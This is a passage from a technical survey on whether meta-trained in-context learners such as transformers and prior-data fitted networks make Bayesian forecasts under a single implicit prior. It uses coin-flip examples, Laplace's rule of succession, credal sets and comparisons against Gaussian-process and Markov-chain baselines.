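# Do in-context learners hold a single implicit prior?

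## Background: priors, predictions and sets of priors

In-context learning is prediction from examples in a model's prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually produce the fourth translation. Much smaller networks can learn in context from numbers or coin flips. Researchers deliberately produce this ability through meta-training, in which they train one network on many sequences, each generated by a newly sampled hidden rule, until the network can learn a new rule from the first few observations of a new sequence. The hidden rule behind a sequence is called its task.

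A Bayesian forecaster approaches the same problem by starting with probabilities for the possible tasks, called the prior. The forecaster revises these probabilities as observations come in and uses the revised probabilities to forecast. In controlled experiments, meta-trained networks make forecasts close to those of a Bayesian with one particular prior, although nobody wrote a prior into the network. This close match doesn't settle whether such a network holds a prior, or whether it holds only one. A single coin is enough to illustrate the question.

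### One coin with an unknown bias

Someone draws a coin from a bag of differently weighted coins and flips it n times. The coin lands heads with probability θ, called its bias. A forecaster sees the flips but not θ, and has to give a probability that the next flip lands heads. In this example, a task is one value of θ. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses this coin setup in its experiments and defines a task more generally as a probability distribution over sequences, specified by a parameter such as the bias.

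The prior is the learner's distribution over tasks before it sees any flips. For the coin, the simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A learner needs some prior because data alone never determine what comes next. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, point out that a fourth-degree polynomial fits the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 perfectly and continues it with 29. Most people would say 5. Both rules fit equally well, so the preference for 5 cannot come from the four numbers alone.

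The likelihood is the probability that a given task assigns to the observations. A coin of bias θ produces a particular sequence with k heads in n flips with probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For a sequence with 7 heads in 10 flips, a bias of 0.7 gives a likelihood about 2.3 times that of a fair coin and about 340 times that of a coin with bias 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the distribution over tasks after the data. With a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 flips, the posterior peaks at 0.7 and still has substantial probability on either side.

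A forecaster needs one number, though, and not a hump. The posterior predictive distribution supplies it by averaging the forecasts of all the tasks, each weighted by its posterior probability. For the coin and the uniform prior this is a ratio of two integrals over θ from 0 to 1:

P(heads next) = ∫ θᵏ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ ÷ ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ

An integral of θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ over that range equals a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. Put that into the top and the bottom, and nearly everything cancels:

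P(heads next) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. It gives 1/2 before any flips and 2/3 after a single head. After 7 heads in 10 flips it gives 8/12, or about 0.67, a little below the observed frequency of 0.7. The uniform prior acts like one extra head and one extra tail in the count. Its effect fades with more data, so 70 heads in 100 flips give 71/102, or about 0.70.

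With a different prior, the same flips give a different forecast. Suppose the bag holds mostly near-fair coins, and the prior counts as ten heads and ten tails instead of the uniform prior's one of each. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the forecast probability of heads is then 17/30, or about 0.57. Someone who saw only the forecasts could tell the two forecasters apart. This is the idea behind an implicit prior, which is a distribution over tasks, if one exists, that would make a Bayesian predict as a trained model does.

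Each observation changes the weights in the forecaster's average, so Ortega and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed blend of all the coins. Under their assumptions (above all that the true task is among those the prior covers), the forecasts converge to the true task's probabilities with enough data. The remaining uncertainty then comes from the randomness of the coin. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and they call the part that more flips would remove epistemic uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) use the spread of the posterior to measure epistemic uncertainty, because a wide posterior means that many tasks are still plausible given the data.

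### What a transformer takes in and puts out

The transformer is the network architecture behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens from a fixed alphabet. A language model's alphabet contains tens of thousands of words and pieces of words, while the alphabet for the coin contains only heads and tails. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and, at each position, combines that list with information from earlier positions through an operation called attention. At each position it then gives every token in the alphabet a probability of coming next. A mask blocks information from later positions, so the forecast after the tenth flip can depend only on the first ten flips.

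One pass over a sequence of 100 flips therefore yields a forecast for each flip. To get a forecast for the first flip, Genewein and colleagues put a vector of zeros in front of the sequence and take the output at that position. Their transformer is tiny by current standards, with a single attention layer. They meta-trained it for 1,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, each 100 flips long, from coins with uniformly distributed biases. Laplace's rule gives the exact Bayesian prediction for that training distribution, so the network's output can be checked at every position. For example, after 7 heads in 10 flips, its probability for heads should be near 0.67.

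The network outputs only forecasts, so anyone who wants to attribute a prior or posterior to it has to infer it from the forecasts or find it among the internal activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends. If the forecast moves from 0.5 to 0.67 over ten flips, the whole change happens in the activations, which start afresh with each new sequence. Some researchers reserve the term "in-context learning" for prompts made of worked examples, which pair inputs with correct outputs. Genewein and colleagues adopt a broader usage that covers any context that improves later predictions, including a run of coin flips.

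Training usually scores forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 2/3 for heads has a loss of 0.41 if the coin lands heads and 1.10 if it lands tails. The loss for a sequence is the sum of the losses for its flips.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a forecast distribution q is from the true distribution p. It is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, which equals the average extra log loss per outcome from forecasting q instead of p. It is zero only when the two agree. Forecasting 0.5 for a coin whose bias is 0.8 adds about 0.19 nats of loss per flip on average. Meta-training lowers average log loss over the sampled tasks, which pushes the network toward the Bayesian forecast for those tasks.

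### A mixture of priors and a set of priors

Now suppose the bag holds only two kinds of coin, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and the forecaster has no information about how many there are of each. One option is to choose weights anyway and form a mixture prior, which is a weighted sum of component priors and is itself a single prior. Here each component puts all its probability on one bias. With equal weights, the probability of heads on the first flip is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5.

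The other response is to choose no weights and use a credal set, which is an unweighted set of probability distributions that together represent a state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the belief state to a committee in which each distribution represents one member's opinions. Such a set is usually convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For the two coins, the convex set contains the prior that is certain of 0.2, the prior that is certain of 0.8, and every mixture of the two. A mixture that puts weight w on the 0.8 coin forecasts 0.2 + 0.6w, so as w runs from 0 to 1 the forecasts fill the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. The equal mixture forecasts 0.5, while the credal set's forecast is the whole interval.

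Machine learning systems often show users the interval itself. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, built a text classifier that outputs an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8, where an ordinary classifier would output a single number, such as 0.7. It runs five prediction heads on the same text and uses their lowest and highest outputs as the ends of the interval.

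It is tempting to think that the uniform prior already does this job, since it covers all the biases from 0.2 to 0.8 and more. It does not. The uniform prior spreads probability over biases and says exactly how much goes where, so it has a definite forecast for every event. A credal set is spread over priors, and for some events it has no single forecast to offer. The difference shows before any data, and so do some differences among the single priors that the first flip hides:

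| Starting point | Heads on the first flip | Heads on both of the first two flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A coin known to be fair | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Uniform prior on the bias | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Equal mixture of biases 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Convex credal set built from 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

The first three rows give the same probabilities for one flip but different probabilities for two. The equal mixture gives two heads a probability of ½ × 0.04 + ½ × 0.64 = 0.34, well above the 0.25 of a fair coin, because a first head is evidence for the 0.8 coin. The flips are therefore dependent under the mixture, even though they are independent for each coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a general defect of averaging a group's opinions, since everyone in the group may regard two events as independent and the events will still be dependent under the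 average.

The case for credal sets rests largely on an example with two coins, one known to be fair and one about which nothing is known. A precise forecaster who reasons from symmetry gives both a 0.5 chance of heads. The philosopher James M. Joyce argues that these are different states of belief, one based on evidence and the other on a lack of it, and that a good representation should show the difference. Credal sets show it by assigning the single value 0.5 to the known coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 to the unknown coin.

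Defenders of single priors answer that a single prior also represents the difference between the two coins, through how the forecast changes after the next flip. The forecast for the fair coin stays the same, while under the uniform prior the forecast of heads for the unknown coin rises to 2/3 if the flip lands heads. The defenders seem right on this narrow point, and the last column of the table supports them. Whether this is enough depends on how mixtures and sets of priors behave as data arrive and when someone has to bet on them.

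### One prior, a set of priors, or no prior

A meta-trained network could stand in any of three relations to all this.

An in-context learner could hold a single prior, in which case some distribution over tasks has a posterior predictive distribution that matches the network's output, at least closely, after every possible sequence of observations. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) gives this view in its title. Its experiments compare a transformer with the exact Bayesian forecast under a mixture prior over several families of tasks, and the difference nearly vanishes after three or four examples. A match of this kind concerns behavior and leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to the prior.

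An in-context learner could hold a set of priors. But a standard transformer outputs exactly one distribution at each position, so a single forecast can't express an interval of probabilities such as 0.2 to 0.8. The model would have to express the set in some other way, such as by producing several outputs instead of one.

A network could also hold no prior. Suppose it forecasts heads with probability 0.62 after heads, heads, tails and 0.55 after tails, heads, heads. Under any prior over coin biases, the forecast depends only on the number of heads and tails. Both runs contain two heads in three flips, so no such prior yields both forecasts. A prior over a wider class of tasks might, if it included coins whose bias drifts over time. The answer "no prior" therefore always depends on which tasks one considers. One can expect some departures of this kind because, as Genewein and colleagues note,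 a network can miss the Bayesian ideal through limited data, limited expressive power, imperfect optimization or inputs unlike those in training.

Researchers who train networks on coin flips choose the training distribution, so they know what the right prior would be. Nobody knows this for language models, because their training text comes from an enormous and mostly unknown collection of tasks. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) puts sequences of biased coin flips into language models' prompts. It concludes that the models implicitly perform Bayesian modeling in simple cases. It also suggests that poor performance in more complex cases may come from poor priors rather than faulty updating, an explanation that assumes the models have priors.

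## Why training on sampled tasks leads to Bayesian prediction

In meta-training, a program draws a coin from a prior over biases, flips it, and scores the network's forecast of each flip by log loss. An optimizer adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. The forecast that minimizes this loss is exactly the posterior predictive distribution under that prior, even though the network never receives the coin's bias and Bayes' rule isn't part of the loss. Ortega and colleagues made this argument for meta-learning in general, and *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) gave a compact version for transformers.

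### The derivation

Write p(θ) for the prior over tasks, D for the observations so far, y for the next observation, and q(y | D) for the probability that the network gives to y after D. Each round of training draws a task θ from p(θ), draws D and then y from that task, and charges the network −log q(y | D). The expected loss is the average charge over all these draws:

L(q) = E[−log q(y | D)]

The charge depends on D and y but not on θ. The average therefore needs only the joint probability of D and y, with the task integrated out:

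p(D, y) = ∫ p(θ) p(D | θ) p(y | D, θ) dθ

Training does not require computing this integral, because a program that draws a new task for each sequence and then discards the task samples from p(D, y).

The joint probability factors into p(D) times p(y | D). The second factor is the probability of the next observation for someone who has seen D and doesn't know the task. By Bayes' rule it equals

p(y | D) = ∫ p(y | D, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

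This is the posterior predictive distribution. Now hold D fixed. The network's expected loss on that prompt is −Σ p(y | D) log q(y | D), summed over the possible values of y. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y | D) log p(y | D) splits this into an entropy H, which is the expected loss of a forecaster who uses p(y | D) itself, and a KL divergence from p to q. Averaging over prompts gives

L(q) = E[H(p(· | D))] + E[KL(p(· | D) ‖ q(· | D))]

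The entropy term doesn't contain q, so training cannot change it. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only if the network's forecast equals the posterior predictive distribution on every prompt that training can produce. That forecast therefore minimizes the loss.

Müller and colleagues state the result as their "Insight 1" for a network that predicts the output for a new input from a dataset of input-output pairs. They call a transformer trained this way a prior-data fitted network (PFN). It performs amortized inference, meaning that the main work of inference is done during training, and each new dataset then needs only one pass through the network. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, applies the same argument to worked examples in a language model's prompt and calls the excess over the minimum loss the "Bayes gap". Fan describes the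 minimizer as unique, but strictly it is unique only up to changes on prompts of probability zero, an exception that matters later in this section.

### How the loss pushes a network toward Laplace's rule

Among a million training sequences from coins with uniformly distributed biases, about 758 will open with the particular run HHTHHHTHTH, which has seven heads and three tails. The coins behind those sequences differ. Many have a bias near 0.7, while others are close to fair and happened to land heads more often. The network receives the same ten flips in each case, so it must give the same forecast. The eleventh flip lands heads in about 505 of these cases, or two thirds, which is the probability given by Laplace's rule of succession, (7 + 1)/(10 + 2).

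Suppose the network's forecast q is currently 0.7, the frequency of heads in the run. On the log-odds scale, the gradient pushes the forecast up by 1 − q when a head follows and down by q when a tail follows. These pushes average to 2/3 − q, which is zero only at q = 2/3, so at 0.7 the average push is slightly downward. Correcting this error improves the forecast very little, since forecasting 0.7 instead of 2/3 raises the expected loss by only 0.0026 nats. Correction matters much more after a single head, where the observed frequency is 1, because a network that forecast heads with certainty would suffer an infinite loss in the third of cases where a tail comes next.

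The entropy term is the lowest average loss any network can reach. For this coin it is 0.693 nats on the first flip, 0.637 on the second and 0.539 on the eleventh. A forecaster who knew every coin's bias would average 0.5. The remaining 0.039 nats on the eleventh flip come from epistemic uncertainty, and further training can't remove them because ten flips aren't enough to determine the coin's exact bias.

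None of this requires a transformer. Ortega and colleagues worked through the same coin example with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one observation at a time and updates an internal memory.

### Why the result is a single prior

A trainer may want a network to handle several kinds of task and write a separate generator for each. Suppose one generator draws coins uniformly and another draws near-fair coins, from the prior that counts as ten heads and ten tails. Every training sequence has to come from one of the two, so the training code must choose between them with some frequency. If it picks the near-fair generator a fraction w of the time, the joint probability of D and y is

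w × p_fair(D, y) + (1 − w) × p_uniform(D, y)

A single prior would produce exactly the same sequences, namely the mixture prior that gives weight w to the near-fair prior and 1 − w to the uniform one. The derivation then applies to that mixture, and the best forecast depends on w:

| Share of training sequences from the near-fair generator | Best forecast of heads after 7 heads in 10 flips |
| --- | --- |
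| 0% | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.653 |
| 50% | 0.609 |
| 90% | 0.574 |
| 100% | 0.567 |

The ten flips are also evidence about which generator produced them. They are about 1.4 times as probable under the near-fair generator as under the other, so the near-fair generator, which had a 50% share in training, gets a posterior weight of 58% in the forecast.

Müller and colleagues used this averaging deliberately. In one experiment, they generated each training dataset from a random neural network by sampling an architecture, then its weights, then the data. The transformer was not given the architecture, so its target was a prediction averaged over all the architectures, each weighted by how often the sampler chose it and how well it fitted the data.

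This objective turns the sampling frequencies into prior weights, even if the trainer has no idea how common the two kinds of coin are and might prefer to keep a credal set without assigning weights. Counting each near-fair sequence twice in the loss has the same effect as sampling it twice as often. The argument assumes that the trainer mixes the generators throughout training. If the near-fair coins appear only in the first half, training in the second half minimizes a loss that gives them no weight, and the network may forget them. The argument also doesn't cover objectives that score a network on its worst generator instead of its average over generators.

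### Bayesian forecasts without a stored posterior

The loss depends only on the forecasts, not on how the network produces them. Laplace's rule needs two counts and a division, so a network that counted heads and flips would reach the minimum loss without representing a distribution over biases. So would an enormous lookup table with one entry for each possible sequence of flips. Müller and colleagues present this as an advantage, because their networks produce the posterior predictive distribution without first constructing the posterior. Ortega and colleagues likewise distinguish a learner that behaves as if it were updating a posterior from one that carries out the update explicitly.

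Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared internal states as well as behavior. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction problems and four two-armed bandits (problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs), each with a known optimal solution. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal solutions. The researchers then fitted a mapping from the LSTM's internal state to the optimal predictor's state, which for a coin is the counts of heads and tails. Forecasts computed from the mapped states stayed close to the LSTM's own. The reverse mapping sometimes failed. They suggest this is probably because heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but can leave the network in different states, and training does not reward merging them.

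In their experiments, the mapping often recovered the optimal predictor's state about as well from an untrained LSTM as from a trained one. A large random network tends to keep a distinct trace of every input history, so a flexible enough mapping can extract the counts from it. Recovering the counts from a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses them. The counts alone also don't determine a posterior, which depends on a prior as well.

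### What the result requires

The derivation identifies the minimizer of an expected loss. A real network approaches that minimizer only under several conditions.

Müller and colleagues prove that the training optimum equals the posterior predictive distribution if some setting of the network's weights can reproduce it. If the network lacks the capacity for this, the best it can reach is the smallest KL divergence from that distribution, averaged over training prompts, and its predictions may not be Bayesian about the full prompt under any prior. For example, if a network can use only the last five coin flips, its best forecast for heads is (j + 1)/7, where j is the number of heads among those five. After a hundred heads in a row, it would give heads a probability of 6/7, or 0.86, while Laplace's rule gives 0.99.

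Training also has to reach the minimum, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Mikulik and colleagues found that separate training runs differed early on but later converged on the optimal behavior. Within a sequence, forecasts for different parts became near-optimal at different times. They worked on small problems with known solutions, and they caution that in harder settings training may not converge to the optimum or the network may be unable to express it. One sign that a network has fallen short is that its predictions depend on the order of independent examples, which Fan treats as a departure from the Bayesian ideal.

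A low average loss can also hide large errors on rare prompts. If the KL term averages 0.001 nats, a prompt that occurs once in ten thousand sequences could have a divergence of 10 nats.

The training data must be effectively unlimited. Müller and colleagues generated new datasets throughout training, and they argue that this rules out overfitting because a lower training loss then always means a closer match to the posterior predictive distribution. (This is true of the expected loss, since the loss on a finite batch is noisy.) The argument fails with a fixed file of 1,000 coin sequences. After twenty flips, most of those sequences have an opening that is unique in the file. The forecast that minimizes loss on the file then gives probability 1 to whichever flip comes next in the file, so minimizing the loss amounts to memorizing the file.

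Limiting the number of tasks has a different effect from limiting the number of sequences. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) drew new sequences at every training step, but in some runs they drew them from only a handful of tasks. The derivation still holds, with a prior concentrated on those few tasks, although a trained network doesn't always predict according to that prior.

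Finally, the result covers only prompts that the training distribution can produce. The KL term weights each prompt by its probability, so a prompt of probability zero contributes nothing, and two networks that differ only on such prompts have the same loss. Suppose the training coins were all two-headed or two-tailed. The prompt "heads, tails" then has probability zero under every task, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero, so the Bayesian prediction is undefined. The network still outputs a prediction, which depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the path that training took.

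A more common case is a sequence longer than those used in training. A Bayesian who assumes the coin's bias is fixed can forecast the 500th flip as easily as the fifth, but a network trained on sequences of 100 flips was never trained to predict the 500th. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the network will generalize that far, though networks sometimes do generalize to longer sequences. Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on 20 steps, and in the examples shown, the LSTMs still tracked the optimal predictor at 30.

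Training barely constrains a model's predictions on either impossible or rare prompts, so the distinction matters little in practice. Aswadi and colleagues trained a transformer on linear regression with only eight tasks, each a fixed vector of coefficients, and then gave it a prompt generated from a new vector. Because the outputs are noisy, the eight tasks could in principle have produced such a prompt, but training would rarely if ever have included one like it. The researchers estimated the model's posterior by letting it extend the prompt with its own forecasts and fitting a regression to the completed sequence. The estimate matched neither the posterior based on the eight training tasks nor the one based on the wider distribution those tasks came from. They leave open whether the model really departs from both or their estimation method fails on such prompts.

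## How closely networks match a known prior

To check a trained network against the exact Bayesian forecast, researchers need a prior simple enough that they can compute that forecast. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) are convenient for this because the trainer writes the prior as a program that generates datasets. Müller and colleagues introduced PFNs in 2021, and others have since used the same method for harder tests and for TabPFN, a practical tool for making predictions from tables of data.

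### How a prior-data fitted network works

A PFN might predict a house's price from its location, given the locations and prices of other houses. Müller and colleagues train it by repeating one loop:

1. Draw a random task from the prior and generate a dataset of N pairs from it.
2. Split the dataset at random into n pairs that the network sees in full and m queries, for which it sees only the inputs.
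3. Score the forecast for each hidden output by log loss and add up the m scores.
4. Adjust the weights by one gradient step and move on to a new dataset.

Because n varies, the network learns to forecast from small datasets as well as larger ones. The trainer only has to be able to sample from the prior. Older approximations to Bayesian inference require probabilities or densities that can be hard to compute for a program that generates random datasets. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples possible tasks roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, which it has to compute up to a constant. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, to the posterior, and it needs the joint density of tasks and data.

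The network is a transformer without positional encodings, the numbers that normally mark each token's place in the sequence. Each observed pair enters as one token, and the forecast for a query depends only on the observed pairs and that query. Shuffling the dataset therefore can't change the forecast, whereas a transformer that reads coin flips one at a time has to learn to ignore their order. But forecasts that ignore order aren't necessarily Bayesian. For example, a network could give heads a probability of 0.9 after one head and 0.6 after two, whatever the order of the flips. Those forecasts fit no prior over coin biases, because under any such prior another head never lowers the forecast of heads.

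For a coin flip, the network needs to output only one number, but a house price can take any value in a range. Müller and colleagues divide the range into buckets, and the network assigns a probability to each. The density is flat within a bucket, so the forecast looks like a bar chart. They set the boundaries so that every bucket is equally probable under the prior (1% each if there are 100), which makes the buckets narrow where outputs are common. If outputs have no upper or lower limit, half of a bell curve replaces the bar at each end. The network never receives the buckets' positions, so it has to learn from the data which ones are neighbors. Unlike a network that outputs only a mean and a variance, it can represent a forecast with two peaks.

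### The 2021 tests

The main test used Gaussian processes, for which the exact forecast has a formula. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel κ(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, and it usually fades with distance. After n noisy observations, the forecast for a new input x is a normal distribution with

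mean = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹Y

variance = κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here Y lists the observed outputs, σ² is the noise variance, G contains the kernel values between observed inputs, and k contains the kernel values between the observed inputs and x. Suppose there is one observation y₁, the kernel equals 1 at distance zero, and the noise variance is 0.1. At a new input whose kernel value with the observed input is 0.8, the forecast has a mean of 0.73y₁ and a variance of 0.52. Far from the observation, where the kernel value is 0, the forecast has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.1, the same as before any data.

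Müller and colleagues trained a prior-data fitted network (PFN) on datasets drawn from a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, then plotted its predictions beside the exact ones. The means and intervals were so close that the researchers used red arrows to mark the most noticeable differences. On datasets with several input features and up to 2,000 examples, the PFN's log loss came very close to that of the exact predictions, which is the lowest possible on average. The difference shrank as the PFN trained on more datasets.

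Users of Gaussian processes rarely know the right kernel settings, such as how quickly the covariance fades, so they often put a prior on the settings too. The forecast then averages over settings and no longer has an exact formula. Müller and colleagues compared their PFN with two standard approximations. MLE-II finds the best-fitting settings and forecasts as if they were certain, while NUTS, an MCMC method, samples many settings. The PFN had a lower loss than both, which means its forecasts were, on average, the closest of the three to the exact answer. Nobody could compute that answer, so how far the PFN still was from it is unknown. Not counting meta-training, the PFN was over 200 times faster than MLE-II and between 1,000 and 8,000 times faster than NUTS.

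They also tested PFNs on about 20 small datasets from real applications, each reduced to a yes-or-no question with 30 labeled examples. A PFN trained on data from random neural networks ranked ahead of XGBoost, a leading method for tabular data. Its expected calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.025, against 0.066 for XGBoost. Because nobody knows the prior behind real tables, this result supports the choice of prior for such data but is little evidence of how closely the network matched the Bayesian answer.

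### TabPFN and growing datasets

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues turned the method into TabPFN in 2022. They trained one network on simulated tables, and a user gives it a new table with some labeled rows and gets predictions for the others without any further training. According to Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, the second version (2025) trained on simulated tables of up to 2,048 rows and stayed highly competitive on tables of up to 10,000. It had 12 attention layers. Its successors, TabPFN-2.5 and the 2026 version, TabPFN-3, have 18 or 24 layers and report markedly better accuracy. (Later sections take up tests of TabPFN's coherence and attempts to obtain credal sets from it.)

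The first TabPFN trained on datasets of at most 1,023 rows, and its predictions still improved when users gave it larger ones. An exact Bayesian forecaster would improve too. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, proves that under suitable conditions the posterior predictive distribution converges to the closest approximation of the truth that the prior allows, even if the prior excludes the truth. But he sees no reason to believe that a network, given a dataset larger than any in its training, behaves like a Bayesian with some implicit prior, so he looks for an explanation that doesn't assume one.

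Nagler treats the trained network as a fixed function from datasets to forecasts, with parameters set by training. He splits its error into variance, which comes from which rows happened to be in the dataset, and bias, which would remain after averaging over many datasets of the same size. If replacing one of n rows changes the forecast by at most a constant times n^(−α), the variance part of the error shrinks at least as fast as n^(1/2 − α), up to a constant, so it vanishes when α is greater than 1/2. Laplace's rule of succession meets this condition. Changing one flip in n moves its forecast by 1/(n + 2), so α is 1 and the variance part of the error shrinks like 1/√n.

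Bias vanishes only if the forecast for an input comes to depend mainly on rows with similar inputs. A function that reports the overall share of sick patients in a large table has almost no variance, but it gives a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old the same risk of disease, however many rows it receives. Nagler finds that the transformers used in PFNs ensure low variance but not this locality, and that adding a simple localization step reduces TabPFN's bias further. A network's accuracy can therefore rise with more data even if its forecasts don't follow from any prior.

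### Whether a transformer can compute the exact forecast

The earlier derivation assumed that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the posterior predictive distribution. Kang and colleagues show how close a transformer can come to this for Gaussian processes. The formulas above require solving a system of linear equations. Kang and colleagues construct weights that make each attention layer carry out one step of an iterative solver, which starts from zero and corrects a fraction of the remaining error at each step. In the one-observation example, with a step size of 0.5, each layer multiplies the error by 0.45, so after twelve layers, less than a ten-thousandth of the initial error remains. In general, the error in the mean and variance falls exponentially with the number of layers. A small network at the end converts the mean and variance into bucket probabilities, which adds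 an error that depends on the width of the buckets.

The construction also suggests why networks can fail on large datasets. The solver converges only if its step size is small compared with the inverse of G's largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue tends to grow with the number of observations, so a step size that works for 100 observations may overshoot for 10,000. Kang and colleagues show that normalizing the attention weights is essential to avoid this. In their simulations, networks without normalization failed on datasets larger than those in training, while normalized ones remained stable.

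Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. The simulations offer indirect support, since trained networks came closer to the exact distribution with more layers and finer buckets, as the theory predicts. In one illustration using Sacramento house prices, a PFN and a Gaussian process agreed closely except in areas with no nearby sales. The Gaussian process estimated its settings from the data, so the PFN may not be the only source of the difference. Still, a forecast far from all observations depends mostly on the prior, so a mismatch there matters more for identifying a network's prior than a match where data are dense.

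### Posteriors over parameters and mixtures of families

In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025), Reuter, Rudner and colleagues trained transformers to sample from the posterior over a task's parameters, which a PFN never produces. They combined a PFN-style encoder with a second network that turns random noise into parameter values, and applied it to regression models and models with hidden factors. The samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC and variational methods. Matching the posterior over parameters is more demanding than matching a forecast of the next observation, because different distributions over parameters can imply the same forecast.

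Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, made the prior harder to match by training transformers on mixtures of function families. Where they could compute the Bayesian forecast, sufficiently large transformers followed it both within a family and across the mixture. On functions from outside the training families, the networks departed from it.

Feder and Urbanke ran a similar test on sequences of tokens in *Learning Source Structure* (October 2026). They trained transformers on an equal mixture of three families of Markov chains, in which the distribution of the next token depends on the current one. After four tokens, two-layer networks had a loss about 0.02 bits per token above the exact forecaster's (one bit is 0.69 nats). With four layers, the excess was 0.005 bits in one training run and 0.0025 in another. So a network trained on a mixture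 prior can come close to the mixture's exact forecast after only a few tokens.

Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, tested a prior over priors. Suppose each driver in a city has an accident rate drawn from an unknown distribution, and a statistician sees only how many accidents each driver had last year. The best estimate of one driver's rate then depends on everyone's counts, because they show what rates are typical. This is an empirical Bayes problem. The fully Bayesian solution, called the hierarchical Bayes estimator, puts a prior on the unknown distribution of rates and averages over it. Cannella and colleagues trained transformers to minimize squared error, so the optimal output is the posterior mean of each rate rather than a forecast distribution.

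The hierarchical estimator is usually hard to compute, so the researchers tested the transformer against it using priors that gave equal weight to just 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions. The difference between the transformer's estimates and the exact ones was very small relative to the exact estimator's regret, which is its extra error compared with someone who knows the true distribution. But the researchers chose the candidates for high regret, from 2,000 random draws, so that regret would be much larger than this difference. Measuring the difference relative to regret therefore makes the match look closer. On inputs longer than those in training, the transformer's estimates fitted a Bayesian who gives each observation reduced weight, a pattern that a later section examines.

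They also prove that, for a broad class of priors over distributions, the hierarchical estimator comes close to the best achievable performance whatever the true distribution of rates, given enough observations. Good performance on new data therefore can't identify the implicit prior, because many priors would have done about as well.

### What agreement in average loss leaves open

How much a match in average log loss shows depends on the test data. If the test tasks come from the training prior, the earlier derivation applies, and a network with near-zero excess loss over the exact Bayesian forecaster makes nearly the same forecasts as it on typical prompts. A match on a single fixed task shows less, because different forecasts can have nearly the same expected loss. For a coin with a bias of exactly 0.7, forecasts of 0.67 and 0.73 have almost the same expected loss, and a forecast of 0.7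 has a lower expected loss than either. Feder and Urbanke note that a network's excess loss can even be negative when it is tested on a single fixed task.

Average loss is also a poor way to tell priors apart. Feder and Urbanke trained one network on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 in equal numbers and another on uniformly distributed biases, then tested both on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. The exact forecasts under the two priors can differ widely early on, such as 0.80 and 0.67 after 7 heads in 10 flips. But over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was only 2.293 bits lower than the second's, or about 0.009 bits per flip. The exact forecasters differed by 2.290 bits, so each network had evidently learned the prior it was trained on. However, an error of 0.01 bits per flip, which would look negligible on most loss curves, would be as large as the difference in loss between the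 two priors.

Errors can also concentrate in one part of a sequence. In another experiment, each of 16 token labels stood for a pair of hidden coordinates, one with two values and the other with eight, and each coordinate followed its own Markov chain. The assignment of labels to pairs changed with every sequence. The exact forecaster averages over 259,459,200 possible assignments. Feder and Urbanke measured each forecaster's regret, here its extra loss per token compared with one that knows the true transition probabilities:

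| Forecaster | Regret after 1,024 tokens (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Exact Bayesian | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.040 |
| Bayesian who ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.134 and 0.143 |

The two-layer networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian forecaster whose prior leaves out the hidden structure. The eight-layer networks, which also trained on more data, were within about 0.002 bits of the exact forecaster at this length. After only 256 tokens, they were 0.022 to 0.025 bits behind it. The data have narrowed down the possible assignments by then, but many remain, so the forecast still requires averaging over them. Testing only at the end of the sequence would have missed most of the error.

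### Tests outside the training distribution
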